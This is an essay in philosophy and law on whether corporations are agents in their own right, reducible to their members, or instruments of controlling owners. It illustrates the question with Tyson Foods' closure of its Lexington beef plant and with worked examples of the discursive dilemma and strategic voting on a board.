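# Are corporations agents in their own right, or tools through which particular humans act?

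## What is being asked when someone asks whether a corporation acts?

A corporation is an organisation that courts treat as a legal person, separate from the people who own it, run it and work for it. Journalists, judges and economists routinely write that corporations want, know and do things, and philosophers have long disagreed about how literally to take such sentences. Some hold that a corporation is an agent in its own right. Others hold that only people act, and that "the company decided" is short for a longer account of what several of them did. A third view is that the corporation is a tool, and that we should look at the people who use it.

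An ordinary business decision makes the dispute concrete. On 21 November 2025 Tyson Foods, an American meat company, announced that it would close its beef plant in Lexington, Nebraska, from 20 January 2026. Dennis and Thompson (2025), in *Economic Impacts of the Tyson Beef Plant Closure in Lexington, Nebraska*, put the plant's workforce at roughly 3,200 and its capacity at almost 5,000 cattle a day, about 4.8 per cent of US beef slaughter.

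When a company closes a plant, people usually report that the company decided to do it. In Tyson Foods' statement, which a local news site printed as *Tyson announces closure of Lexington, NE beef facility* (2025), "the company will end operations" at Lexington, and Tyson Foods "recognizes the impact" on its workers. Those sentences don't identify any person as the one who decided.

One could also say that the directors decided on the closure. Suppose the board approved it, as boards commonly do with decisions of this size. Tyson Foods listed fifteen directors after its next annual meeting. On this description, the closure is something a group of people did, using figures that managers gave them.

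Or one could report that the controlling shareholder decided. According to a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, each Class B share in Tyson carries ten votes, compared with one for each Class A share, and the Tyson Limited Partnership, a vehicle of the founding family, controlled nearly all of Class B in September 2024. Tyson Foods' *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report that American listed companies file with the regulator, lists 283,045,085 Class A and 70,009,005 Class B shares in October 2025. If the partnership's holding had changed little since September 2024, its Class B shares made up about a fifth of all shares and carried about 71 per cent of the votes. Directors who defied the partnership over Lexington could therefore have lost their seats, though this does not show that the partnership ordered the closure.

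The three reports are consistent with one another, and a careful journalist might use all of them in one article. People disagree about which of them describes what happened and which are convenient ways of talking.

### The corporation and its people in law

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, a study of legal personality, divides legal persons into natural persons, whom legal systems recognise because they are human, and juridical persons, which are non-human entities with legal rights and duties. The corporation is the most common juridical person. It has separate personality, so it owns property, makes contracts, and brings and defends lawsuits in its own name. It also has perpetual succession, which means that it remains the same legal person when its members die, resign or sell their shares. Tyson Foods, for example, dates from 1935 and has had four generations of family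 leadership, and a loan that it took out under one chief executive binds it under the next. A corporation's shareholders also have limited liability. If it cannot pay its debts, they lose what they put into their shares, but creditors cannot normally take their personal assets, such as their houses. In Chesterman's account, continuity and limited risk were the practical purpose of corporate personality from the medieval guilds onwards. However, where someone has used a corporation to commit fraud or injustice, a court may "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the people behind it liable.

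Lawyers have explained this arrangement in several ways. On the aggregate theory, the corporate person is shorthand for private arrangements among natural persons. On the fiction and concession theories, it is a creation of the state; in 1819 the US Supreme Court described the corporation as "invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". On the realist theory, a corporation develops its own interests and identity. Chesterman finds the realist theory more popular with theorists and sociologists than with legislators and judges. Lawyers now try applying all of these theories to AI systems.

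The humans of a corporation fall into four roles.

- Shareholders own the shares, elect the directors and vote on a short list of other matters. At Tyson's annual meeting these included the choice of auditor, a stock plan and the pay of the top executives.
- Directors, sitting together as a board, have authority over the business as a whole, and they appoint and dismiss the officers.
- Officers, such as the chief executive, run the business from day to day and sign contracts on its behalf.
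- Employees, of whom Tyson had about 133,000 in September 2025, do the rest of the work, each within the authority that goes with the post.

One person can occupy several of these roles. Four of the fifteen Tyson directors have the surname Tyson.

### Agents, principals and mandates

The word "agent" causes confusion because different disciplines use it in nearly opposite senses. In law and economics, an agent is a party who acts on behalf of another, the principal. A Tyson employee who buys cattle is an agent in this sense, and the company is the principal. Economists often describe the directors and officers as agents of the shareholders.

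Philosophers use "agent" differently from lawyers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, very generally, as a being with the capacity to act, and the standard conception ties action to intention. Such a being need not serve anyone, so a corporation could be a principal in the lawyer's sense and an agent in the philosopher's. People who ask whether corporations are agents are using the philosopher's sense.

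Two narrower notions, legal agency and moral agency, should also be distinguished from this one. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) defines legal agency as the ability of a legal person to create, alter or extinguish rights and duties by acting. A newborn child is a legal person but has little legal agency. A moral agent is one whose intentions and motives are open to moral assessment, and Fourie points out that an entity's acts can have legal consequences even if it is far from being a moral agent.

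The most widely discussed account of what a group must be like to count as an agent in the philosophical sense comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises their conditions, which are meant to be necessary and jointly sufficient. An agent must have representational states, such as beliefs about how things are; motivational states, such as desires or preferences about how things should be; and the capacity to process the two and act on them. The account is functional, meaning that a state counts as a belief because of what it does in the system, regardless of whether the system consists of neurons, circuits or office workers.

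Tyson has plausible candidates for all three. Its annual report records that market-ready cattle are scarce and that the timing of any recovery in herds is uncertain. The company measures each division's profit by operating income, which gives it something like a goal, and it can shut a plant. The definition's more demanding requirement is that these elements be connected, so that the record of cattle supplies helps cause the cut in capacity by way of the goal. If the directors ignore a forecast and follow a hunch, the forecast is not the company's belief in any useful sense.

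Some philosophers would refuse to call a group's state a belief even if it functioned perfectly as one. Manuel Velasquez, whose objection Fourie reports, reserves intrinsic intentionality for individual persons, because each has a conscious mind in which beliefs and purposes literally reside. Groups have intentions only in an "as-if" sense, by analogy or because somebody has declared that they count as having them. On his view, List and Pettit have described only when the analogy is useful. More facts about meatpacking would not settle this disagreement, which is about where the threshold for agency lies.

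If corporations do have goals, it is hard in practice to know where to look for them. A corporation's formal mandate consists of the instructions to its members in its charter, policies and stated purposes. Tyson's stated purpose is to bring high-quality food "to every table in the world, safely, and affordably", and its core values include creating value for shareholders, customers, communities and employees. Nobody could work out from these whether to close the Lexington plant. Dennis and Thompson project that the closure will eliminate more than 7,000 jobs in Nebraska, including those at the plant, and cost the state $3.3 billion a year. That is plainly bad for communities and employees but may be good for shareholders, and Tyson does not rank its stated values.

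The operative mandate is what members are rewarded and punished for doing in practice. Tyson Foods reports that it continually measures the performance of its cattle buyers, and whatever those measurements favour is part of the operative mandate, regardless of the published values. The operative mandate is usually the better guide to a corporation's goals, just as a year of someone's conduct is a better guide to their priorities than a list of resolutions. A member deviates by departing from the operative mandate, whether by fiddling expenses or by refusing an order on grounds of conscience. An employee can therefore deviate by following the formal mandate.

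### Three answers

Realists about group agency hold that some groups, including corporations, meet the conditions for agency as groups, so that "the company decided" can be literally true. In *Group agency*, List and Pettit argue that such agents exist over and above the individuals who compose them. Peter French had defended a similar view in 1979. In French's account, a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for reaching corporate decisions, which turns the intentions and acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation. One director may vote to close a plant because of cattle prices and another to please the chairman, but under the rules their votes make a single decision with a single official reason. Realists need not believe in a disembodied corporate mind. List's argument, as Fourie presents it, is that social scientists represent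 firms, courts and states as pursuing goals and could not otherwise make sense of what these organisations do. Another argument, the discursive dilemma, starts from the fact that a group's majority judgments can contradict one another even when each voter's judgments are consistent.

Reductionists hold that whatever a corporation does can be fully explained by its members' attitudes, choices and relations. H. D. Lewis, whom Fourie cites, held a similar view soon after the Second World War. He thought that only individual people act and bear responsibility, and that a sentence about what a group did is shorthand for many sentences about what each person did. Velasquez likewise holds that actions always originate in a corporation's members. He grants that the corporation shapes the intentions it carries out, but a reductionist can accept this, since people at work do come to want and notice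 things that they otherwise would not. The word "relations" is also broad enough to include who reports to whom and who can dismiss whom, so French's organisation chart may itself be a description of the members and their relations.

On the instrument view, a corporation is a tool that identifiable people, such as owners or executives, use to pursue their own ends. Applying the view to a given company requires naming those people and their ends, which makes it the easiest of the three views to check against events. At Tyson the obvious candidate is the family partnership, but its block of votes is only a means of control. One would still have to show that the partnership's wishes determined what happened at Lexington. Pettit rejects the view for the groups he counts as agents, writing in *How to tell if a group is an agent* (2014) that they are not "fronts for individual agents". Some corporations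 certainly are fronts, since courts sometimes pierce the corporate veil to hold the people behind them liable, but how typical they are is a matter for evidence.

Reductionism and the instrument view are different claims, though they are easily confused because both turn attention from the company to people. A traffic jam consists only of drivers, vehicles and a road, but no driver is using it for anything. The same could be true of a meat company whose shares are spread over a million small investors. Its buyers pay what they must for cattle, its accountants report the losses, its directors apply a standard rule about unprofitable plants, and a plant closes although nobody in the chain wanted it to. A reductionist can explain every step, but a defender of the instrument view can't identify anyone who was using the company to close the plant.

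Something can also be both an agent and a tool. A sheepdog has its own perceptions and aims, but the shepherd uses it. A realist could accept that a family uses Tyson Foods and still hold that the company is an agent.

### Four questions under one heading

People who argue about whether a corporation acts are often answering different questions. The question may be whether corporate agents exist in addition to human ones, what best explains a corporation's behaviour, who is to blame for it, or whom the law treats as the actor.

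The legal question is the easiest to separate from the others. Chesterman quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who observed in 1926 that courts and legislators do their work without agreeing on the nature of legal personality, "sometimes without any conception or theory at all". Legal persons now include temples in India and a river in New Zealand, and a judge can accept this without believing that the river has intentions. Roman law classed slaves as property, although they had beliefs and purposes like anyone else. Legal personality is therefore neither proof of agency nor a requirement for it.

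Whether group agents exist is also a separate question from whether we need them to explain anything. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, discusses a position with roots in Thomas Hobbes, on which a group becomes an agent when its members authorise somebody to speak and act for them. On this "redundant" form of realism, the group agent exists, but everything one might want to say about it can be put in terms of individuals. Someone might also think that only humans act and still favour blaming corporations, because blame gives managers a reason to behave better. List and Pettit, however, hold that whether companies are genuine agents determines both how to explain their behaviour and whether to hold them responsible. Their claim needs an argument, and someone could accept one half of the claim and reject the other.

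Ordinary evidence bears most directly on the question about explanation. The main test is whether a corporation's behaviour stays the same when its people change. Because corporations have perpetual succession, this can be checked when directors retire, chief executives move on or families sell their shares. If newcomers with different habits and opinions keep making their predecessors' choices, the particular people explain little, and the corporation's structure and operative mandate probably explain more. If the behaviour changes with a new controlling owner but not with new directors or staff, the instrument view gains support.

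Such evidence is easy to misread. The Reuters report *Tyson Foods to close major U.S. beef plant as cattle supplies dwindle* (Polansek) connects the closure to US cattle supplies at their lowest level in nearly 75 years. A different board would have faced the same shortage and might well have closed the plant too. But every other meatpacker faces it as well, and behaviour that any firm would show in the same market is weak evidence that this firm has goals of its own. Stronger evidence would be two companies that responded differently to the same shortage and continued to do so after each had replaced its leadership. Those replaced must also include the people suspected of control. Tyson's directors can change while the partnership keeps its votes, and the instrument view predicts that the company's behaviour would then stay steady from one board to the next.

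The test is less of a problem for reductionists. They can reply that the newcomers behave like their predecessors because they have the same bonuses, superiors and colleagues, and that these are all facts about members and their relations. To challenge reductionists, a realist needs a case in which the corporation's judgement on some matter differs from its members' judgements.

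## Can a corporation hold a view that none of its members holds?

In 1979 Peter French made an early attempt to show that a corporation can at least have reasons of its own. He wanted to hold corporations morally responsible, and he thought they could be responsible only if they acted intentionally. He therefore needed a corporate intention that was more than some executive's intention, and he looked for it in the corporation's internal decision structure, with its organisation chart and rules. Some rules are procedural, such as the number of directors who must attend for a vote to be valid. Others are policies, and French held that a company acts for corporate reasons when its act carries out an established policy.

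If a meat company's board votes to close a plant under its policy on plants that lose money, that policy is the company's reason, even if one director voted for the closure because a rival had bribed him.

Critics objected that organisation charts and rulebooks do not reflect how companies make decisions. A defender of French could reply that informal rules are also part of the structure, which would mean looking for a company's reasons in its operative mandate. A more basic limit of French's argument is that, in the bribery case, the company's reason differs from one director's, but most of the directors share its judgement that the plant should close. A reductionist can say that "the company's reason" is a label the directors have agreed to put on their decision. A judgement that the directors reject would be harder to explain away.

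### Three directors and a plant

Legal scholars found the ingredients of such a case in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, take from them the example of three judges who must find a defendant liable if a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it. The same problem can arise in a boardroom. Imagine a company with three directors, Adams, Brown and Clark, and a policy of closing a plant if, and only if, cattle will stay scarce for years and the company's other plants can take over the work. The directors hold these opinions:

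| | Will cattle stay scarce? | Can other plants cope? | Close the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | yes | yes | yes |
| Brown | yes | no | no |
| Clark | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director applies the policy correctly. Yet a majority accepts each premise, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This can happen because the majorities consist of different people. Adams and Brown think cattle will stay scarce, Adams and Clark think the other plants can cope, and only Adams thinks both.

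The plant stays open if the directors vote only on the conclusion, but it closes if they vote on the premises and apply the policy to the results. Lawyers called this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call it the discursive dilemma, because a group has to choose between following the majority of its members on every question and having a consistent set of judgements.

However, when the board votes on the premises in this case, the company ends up with exactly the opinions that Adams has. To get a view that nobody holds, we can add a third condition to the policy, that the company can afford to close the plant, and suppose that each director doubts a different condition.

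| | Will cattle stay scarce? | Can other plants cope? | Can we afford it? | Close the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | yes | yes | no | no |
| Brown | yes | no | yes | no |
| Clark | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Suppose a company's policy is to close a plant if, and only if, three conditions are met, and each of its three directors rejects a different condition. Every condition passes by two votes to one. If the board decides by voting on the conditions, the company must close a plant that all three directors want to keep open. List and Pettit's version concerns an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The problem can also arise in larger groups. With ten directors and ten conditions, each director could reject a different condition, so every condition would pass by nine to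 one and all ten directors would oppose the closure.

The example shows that a company could hold such a view, but not how often this happens. Boards usually vote on proposals for action, and a motion to close a plant would fail if every director opposed it. The pattern is more plausible where different people settle different premises. Cattle buyers might supply the forecast, the operations department the estimate of spare capacity and the finance department the cost. A standing rule could then turn their answers into a decision to close the plant, even if nobody involved thought it wise. Directors who foresee the result of a vote on the premises can also vote strategically. Lars Moen has used this point to argue for dropping group agents from explanations altogether.

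### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can remove the conflict if it meets a few conditions that majority voting also meets. They consider a group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim. A voting rule turns their individual judgements into the group's judgements. The conditions are as follows.

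- Universal domain: the rule must work for any combination of opinions that the members might have, as long as each member's own opinions are rational.
- Anonymity: it must not matter who holds which opinions. If Adams and Brown exchanged all their opinions, the result would stay the same.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to a question must depend only on the members' answers to that question, and it must depend on them in the same way for every question. If the same people accept two propositions, the group must accept both or neither.
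- Rational output: the group's judgements must be complete, so that it accepts either each proposition or its denial, and consistent, so that it never accepts both. They must also be deductively closed, which means that the group accepts whatever follows from its other judgements, if it is among the propositions under consideration.

The two-premise vote is enough to prove the theorem for three people. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters counts, so the group must give the same answer on propositions with equal support. Let P be the proposition that cattle will stay scarce, and Q the proposition that the other plants can cope. Two directors accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that P and Q are not both true. Since each of the three propositions has two supporters, the group must accept all of them or none.

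If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because it accepts P and accepts Q but denies that both are true. If it accepts none, it has not denied that P and Q are both true, so completeness requires it to accept that they are. But P follows from that, and the group has not accepted P. Either way, the group's judgements break one of the requirements.

For larger odd-numbered groups, List adds people in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, which keeps the three totals equal. In an even-numbered group, half the members can accept that P and Q are both true while the other half deny it, and under the rule the group must then accept both answers or neither.

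The proof depends on the logical connections between the questions but not on the threshold for acceptance, so the theorem also covers rules that require two thirds of the votes or unanimity. Dietrich and List (2009), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, start from later results on which sets of propositions a group can judge rationally under related conditions. One of those conditions is that the group must adopt any judgement on which all its members agree, which a board violates if it closes a plant against the wishes of every director.

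### What organisations give up

Real organisations do reach decisions, so List and Pettit conclude that these organisations relax at least one of the conditions. A group can relax universal domain by discussing a matter until its members' opinions fall into a suitable pattern. In the pattern List identified, the members could stand in one line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. If the number of members is odd, majority voting then always gives the opinions of the person in the middle.

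Many corporate bodies relax anonymity. In List and Pettit's account, directors have implicit authority to keep the organisation's judgements coherent, whatever the other members think, although shareholders may revolt. Shares with extra votes also breach anonymity. A shareholder with a majority of the votes, as the founding family's partnership probably has at Tyson Foods, can settle every question that shareholders decide by simple majority, so the results will be as consistent as that shareholder's opinions.

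A group can also relax completeness and leave some questions open. If it has *k* questions to answer, it can accept only those answers that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. Fewer than one member in *k* then rejects each accepted answer. Even if every rejection came from a different person, these people would not make up the whole group, so at least one member must agree with every accepted answer. Since that member is consistent, the group is too. In the three-condition case there are four questions, so an answer needs more than three quarters of the votes, which on a board of three means all of them. The company would keep the plant open, since everyone wants that, but would have no official view on cattle, capacity or cost. List and Pettit warn that a group that acts only when nearly everyone agrees may be unable to get anything done.

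A company that uses any of these methods never holds a view that none of its members holds, as long as any relaxing of anonymity gives one person the authority. At least one person always shares the company's view, whether that is the middle member, the person in charge, or a member who agrees with every accepted answer.

Premise-based voting relaxes systematicity, because the members' votes settle the premises but have no direct effect on the conclusion. The realist's most striking example depends on this method, which has its own difficulties. Nothing about a proposition marks it as a premise, as List and Pettit acknowledge, and people may disagree about which questions should come first. The order of the questions can decide the outcome. Suppose the board in the two-premise case votes on the closure first and rejects it, then accepts that cattle will stay scarce. Its policy now implies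 that the other plants cannot cope, although most directors think they can. Whoever sets the agenda may therefore have more influence than any single voter.

Groups also decide questions at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes by majority in January to promise lower taxes and in June to promise more defence spending, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. By then its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently say. A company is in the same position when it has announced a dividend or signed a long contract. One solution is to let earlier decisions always bind later ones, but Townsend reports that Pettit thinks this too rigid, because a person who finds that their beliefs imply something unbelievable sometimes does better to give up one of them.

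*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) describes a more flexible procedure, the straw vote. The members vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against their earlier votes. If it fits, they adopt it provisionally. If it does not, they find the smallest set of votes that conflict and discuss which to reject. They may leave this to a committee. If nobody will give way, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

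In the three-condition case, a straw vote would leave the directors with a choice. They could drop the finding that the company can afford the closure, which would make the company's opinions match Adams's, or they could keep all three findings and close the plant, which would give the company a view that matched nobody's. Pettit emphasises that the members must construct a position that departs from the majority somewhere, and that the votes do not determine where. This is what he means when he writes that such a group has a mind of its own.

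### How the company's view depends on its members' views

None of this requires anything in the company besides its people and how they deal with one another. In *Group agency and supervenience* (2010), List and Pettit say that a group's judgements supervene on its members' contributions, meaning that the judgements cannot differ unless the contributions differ in some way.

They add that the dependence must be "setwise" rather than "proposition-wise". All the directors in the three-condition case oppose the closure, and so would all the directors on a board where each of the three rejects every condition. But if both boards vote on the premises, the first company judges that its plant should close and the second judges that its plant should stay open. So a company's judgement on closure can be worked out from its directors' opinions on every question and the procedure they use, but not from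 their opinions on closure alone.

The same three directors with the same opinions would keep the plant open if they voted on the conclusion, so the company's view depends on its procedure as well as on their opinions. Supervenience therefore holds only if the facts about the members include the procedure that they follow and are willing to keep following. A reductionist can accept this, since a shared procedure is a relation among the members. But the voting cases do rule out a simpler reductionism, on which "the company thinks that the plant should close" is short for "most of its directors think so".

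### From a judgement to an agent

A group can reach a judgement of its own without being an agent. A panel might award a prize by adding up marks for style, originality and research, announce a winner that none of the judges would have chosen, and disband the same afternoon. The panel is not an agent because it pursues no continuing goal.

Pettit holds that an agent must also be able to pursue its purposes in different circumstances. He contrasts a company with a group of strangers on a beach who form a chain to rescue a drowning child. The strangers act together, but nothing about how they are organised determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company has procedures for deciding what to do when its circumstances change, and these continue to work when its staff change. In *The Conversable Responsible Corporation*,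 Pettit therefore counts corporations as agents "in a straightforward sense".

The functional account of belief, which defines beliefs by what they do, also applies to the voting cases. When a company decides by premises, the recorded findings about cattle, capacity and cost lead to the closure, and the directors' opinions about closure have no effect. The findings therefore guide the company's action as beliefs guide a person's. This is a good reason to attribute the judgement to the company, and a stronger one than the disagreement between the company and its directors.

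But a group doesn't have to disagree with its members to be an agent either. The partners in a small firm might agree about everything, and the firm could still gather information, update its plans and pursue its goals. If agency consists in this kind of organisation, the firm would be an agent even though its views were always the partners' views. The discursive dilemma is better understood as a reply to the view that a group's attitudes are always just those of some or all of its members.

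In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) distinguishes several ways of denying that group agents are real. Some people treat talk of group agency as metaphor. Others attribute the agency to a particular person or set of people, which comes close to the instrument view. Still others think that social theory can do without group agents. The three-condition case counts most clearly against attributing the company's judgement to particular people, because no one in the example holds it. The case is much weaker against the claim of metaphor, because Manuel Velasquez could say that the company judges "as if" it believed the plant should close, and no arrangement of votes would prove him wrong. It also leaves open whether social theory needs group agents, since one can describe every step of the vote by naming the directors and the procedure.

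Pettit also gives the company's official voice a large role. In his account, members authorise a person or a procedure to speak for the group, and what this voice declares becomes the group's attitude because the members act accordingly. A company therefore cannot excuse a broken promise by saying that it had misread its own mind, as a person sometimes can. But this account depends on members going along with what the voice declares, and they may not. A company may announce that it puts safety first and then promote the managers who cut corners. Its members are then following the operative mandate, and a functional account should look there for the company's goals. Pettit allows that a group has further attitudes besides those its voice spells out. When these conflict with what the voice declares, however, the company's statement is weak evidence of what it believes.

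The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen defends group agency in another way, through interpretationism. She follows Daniel Dennett's idea that we can predict what something will do by treating it as rational and asking what it ought to believe and want. On this view, if such predictions work reliably and we gain something by making them, the thing has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. Pettit calls Tollefsen's account a broadly congenial alternative to his own, and the two accounts usually lead to the same conclusions about companies. A company that accepted all the premises for closing a plant but denied the conclusion would be hard to interpret and hard to run.

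Interpretationists and functionalists could disagree about a company that reliably cut its capacity whenever herds shrank, although nobody could find a forecast, a vote or a habit that connected the two. An interpretationist could say that the company believes cattle are scarce, because this description lets an outsider predict what it will do. A functionalist would want to find the state that plays the role of the belief. Interpretationism is easier for outsiders to apply, since competitors and regulators can rarely see how a company reaches its decisions. The risk is that interpretationists will count too many things as agents. For example, one might say that the cattle market "wants" to raise prices when herds shrink. An interpretationist would have to reply that supply and demand predict prices better than any desire of the market does, and a reductionist will try to say the same about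 companies.

### Can people turn themselves into a group agent?

Townsend doubts that inconsistent majorities are always a problem. He imagines a television station that asks three viewers about showing Olympic diving in place of a regular programme. One would drop *Mad Men*, another would drop *Game of Thrones*, and the third doesn't want the diving at all. So a majority wants to replace one of the two programmes, but each programme also has a majority for keeping it. This may be inconvenient for the station, but the viewers simply disagree and haven't made a mistake. If inconsistency is a failure only in something that is already a single agent, the discursive dilemma cannot explain how a group becomes an agent.

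Townsend thinks Pettit can meet this objection. Unlike the viewers, the members of a court or a company share a purpose. Each member intends that they achieve it together and intends to do their part, partly because they believe the others intend the same, and all of them know this. Inconsistent decisions would get in the way of that purpose, so the members have a reason to avoid them before any group agent exists. If the viewers bought the television station together, their inconsistent votes would become a problem for them too.

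In the second stage of Pettit's account, the members respond by adopting procedures that make the group rational. Townsend argues that this stage is incoherent. A person can intend to do their own part in a joint action, but to make the group rational, the members must let its reasoning override their own judgements. Townsend thinks they then serve as parts of the group's machinery instead of acting as independent agents, and he does not think people can jointly intend to do that.

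In his view, adopting a straw-vote procedure does not solve the problem. Pettit distinguishes a creature that is rational because of how it is built from one that reasons, meaning it examines its own attitudes and tries to correct them. In an individual, the whole person reasons. If the same is true of groups, a group must already be an agent when it holds its first straw vote, so straw votes cannot have made it one.

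The objection seems too strong. Three directors can each understand premise-based voting, foresee that they will sometimes dislike its results, and vote to adopt it anyway because they prefer an occasional bad result to constant argument. People regularly agree to be bound by arbitrators for the same reason. The straw vote is also less mysterious than Townsend suggests. Brown notices that two resolutions conflict, Clark proposes withdrawing one of them, and they vote. Individuals can do all of this, and if they do it regularly, the result may be an organisation with a stable set of judgements. Such an organisation can be an agent even if none of the steps that produced it was its own act.

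But this reply creates a problem for the realist. If what Brown noticed and Clark proposed is enough to explain how the company first became consistent, the same kind of explanation might be enough for everything it does later. Pettit wants the reasoning to belong to the group, but the more fully he explains it by what the members do, the less obvious it is that the group's reasoning is anything more than that.

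Townsend tentatively suggests that a group becomes an agent partly because others recognise it as one. Customers, lenders and courts hold a company to what it said last year, which gives its members a reason to keep its statements consistent. This plausibly describes the pressure companies face. However, recognition cannot be enough by itself, since lenders and courts also deal with shell companies that have no staff and make no decisions of their own.

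### Are human beings the only natural persons?

The philosopher Carol Rovane accepts that there are group agents but argues that List and Pettit do not take this idea far enough. They treat the company as an agent, yet they still treat each human being as a natural person whose unity as an agent comes first. Rovane finds this combination unstable. In her view, nothing is a unified agent simply by nature, and having a human body or living a human life does not guarantee unity. Agents achieve it by bringing their beliefs and aims together into a single point of view from which they deliberate. Several people can do this together, and a single human being can do it over a whole life or only part of one.

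Clark thinks the plant should stay open but reasons in the boardroom from findings that imply it should close. On Rovane's account, some of Clark's thoughts may belong to the company's point of view and the rest to a smaller agent, made up of what remains of Clark's life. She argues that when a group achieves rational unity, the human beings within it typically lose the unity of their whole lives. No whole human being would then hold the judgement that the plant should close, although the thinking behind it would take place in parts of several human beings.

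Pettit can reply to this. In *Corporate Agency* (2017) he calls incorporated groups "bona fide agents" but also artificial ones, which lack many of the features that distinguish natural persons. In *Five elements of group agency* he says that members must intentionally go along with what the group requires, even if unwillingly, and remain answerable for what they contribute. Clark can apply a policy, regret the result and resign the next day. These are most easily understood as the acts of one person in a role, just as a barrister may argue for a client she privately believes is in the wrong.

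That reply may preserve Clark's unity in ordinary cases, but it does not fully answer Rovane. If something is an agent because it forms consistent judgements and acts on them, List and Pettit cannot use these capacities alone to explain why human beings have a special standing that companies lack. They could appeal to consciousness or the capacity to suffer. Human beings would then be special because of something other than their agency, and a company could be fully an agent without having any claim to be treated as a person.

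## Can everything a corporation does be explained by its members' choices?

The voting cases rule out the simplest form of reductionism, on which a company thinks whatever most of its directors think. A more careful reductionist also considers how the directors vote, what each of them wants, and what each expects the others to do. The philosopher Lars Moen takes this approach in *Redundant Group Agency* (2019). List and Pettit rely on procedures such as voting on the premises to keep a group's judgements consistent. Moen observes that these procedures can give members reasons to vote against their own beliefs, and that these reasons are facts about individuals.

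Moen judges group agency by a test that List and Pettit accept. We should treat a group as an agent only if doing so helps us explain and predict what it does, and we should not credit it with more of a mind than the explanation needs. If the members' aims and the voting rule already account for a company's decisions, the company's own beliefs and desires are redundant.

### A dishonest vote

A board of three is deciding whether to close a plant. Adams accepts both premises for closing it, that cattle will stay scarce and that the other plants can cope. Brown accepts only the first premise, and Clark only the second. If they vote honestly on the premises, each premise wins a majority and the plant closes, although Brown and Clark want to keep it open. Brown can prevent this by voting against the first premise.

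| | Will cattle stay scarce? | Can other plants cope? | Result under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | yes | yes | close |
| Brown | no (believes yes) | no | keep open |
| Clark | no | yes | keep open |
| Majority of votes | no | yes | keep open |

Only Adams now votes yes on cattle, so that premise fails and the plant stays open. Clark could also have kept it open by voting no on the other plants. Neither director needs to know how the other will vote. Under this rule an extra no can never help close the plant, so a director who cares only about keeping it open loses nothing by rejecting both premises.

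If we know that Brown and Clark both have this aim, we can predict that the plant will stay open. They probably won't both vote honestly, because either of them could save the plant by changing one vote. Once at least one has done so, neither can gain by changing back. Game theorists call such a stable combination of choices a Nash equilibrium. We can make this prediction from the directors' aims and the rule for counting votes, without attributing any beliefs to the company. Someone who relied on the company's records would find an official view that cattle will not stay scarce, although two of the three directors think they will.

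Moen gives the example of a political party that votes on whether greenhouse gases cause global warming and whether, if they do, the party should support cuts in emissions. All the members accept the climate science, but two thirds of them oppose the cuts and vote no on both questions. Honest votes would also have defeated the cuts, but the opponents cannot be sure how others will vote, so they vote no on the first question as extra protection. As a result, the party denies something that every member believes. Moen argues that an outsider who treated the party as a rational agent would expect it to accept well-supported facts, and could not make sense of its denial without looking at the members.

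The outsider may find the party's denial easier to predict than Moen supposes. Anyone who knew that the party opposed cuts in emissions could guess that it would dispute the science, as people often do when facts are inconvenient. Moen considers this comparison by imagining a woman called Linda, who denies that emissions cause warming because she wants to keep consuming as much as she does. He replies that Linda has no smaller agents inside her with strategies of their own. That is true, but it concerns how the false belief came about, and an outsider may still be able to predict the party's denial as easily as Linda's.

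### Can a company keep its members honest?

A company can't eliminate tactical voting just by choosing a better voting rule. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when there are three or more possible outcomes, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes gives a voter a reason to misstate their preferences. Dietrich and List later proved a similar result for judgements. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, adds that whoever sets the agenda can influence the result without lying. If Brown sets the agenda and puts only the closure to a vote, the board rejects it by two to one.

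List and Pettit were aware of this problem. They show that a suitable rule can make honesty the best policy if the propositions that members care about are independent of one another and can serve either as premises or as conclusions. If the directors care only about the closure, for example, the board can vote on it directly, and nobody has a reason to lie. The remedy fails if members care about logically connected propositions, as when Brown cares about the closure and Clark about whether the other plants can cope. For such cases, List and Pettit suggest changing what members care about. In a company where people admire colleagues who give their honest opinion, Brown might come to care more about being right about cattle than about saving the plant. Moen objects that this idealises people, although List and Pettit wanted an account that works for "real people, who behave strategically when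 this is expedient".

The objection shows that group agency is fragile, not that it is absent. A company could ask its buyers for a cattle forecast before anyone mentions a closure, or tie their bonuses to the forecast's accuracy. Neither measure guarantees honesty, but both reduce what the buyers can gain by lying. Moen allows that treating a group as an agent sometimes works, but claims that it works less reliably than treating a person as one.

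### When everyone votes honestly

Moen needs a different explanation for the decisions of boards with no tactical voters. He points out that honest voters could have voted otherwise, and takes their honesty to reveal a preference. If Brown votes honestly, knowing this will close the plant, Brown must care more about the company's view on cattle than about the plant. Moen calls such preferences reason-oriented, in contrast to outcome-oriented preferences, which concern the final decision.

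Moen then argues that these preferences, not the procedure, determine the result. If Brown and Clark care about the outcome, they can keep the plant open by voting honestly on the closure or tactically on the premises. If they care about the premises, the plant closes under both procedures. They would support closure even in a direct vote, because rejecting it would commit the company to rejecting a premise that one of them wants it to accept.

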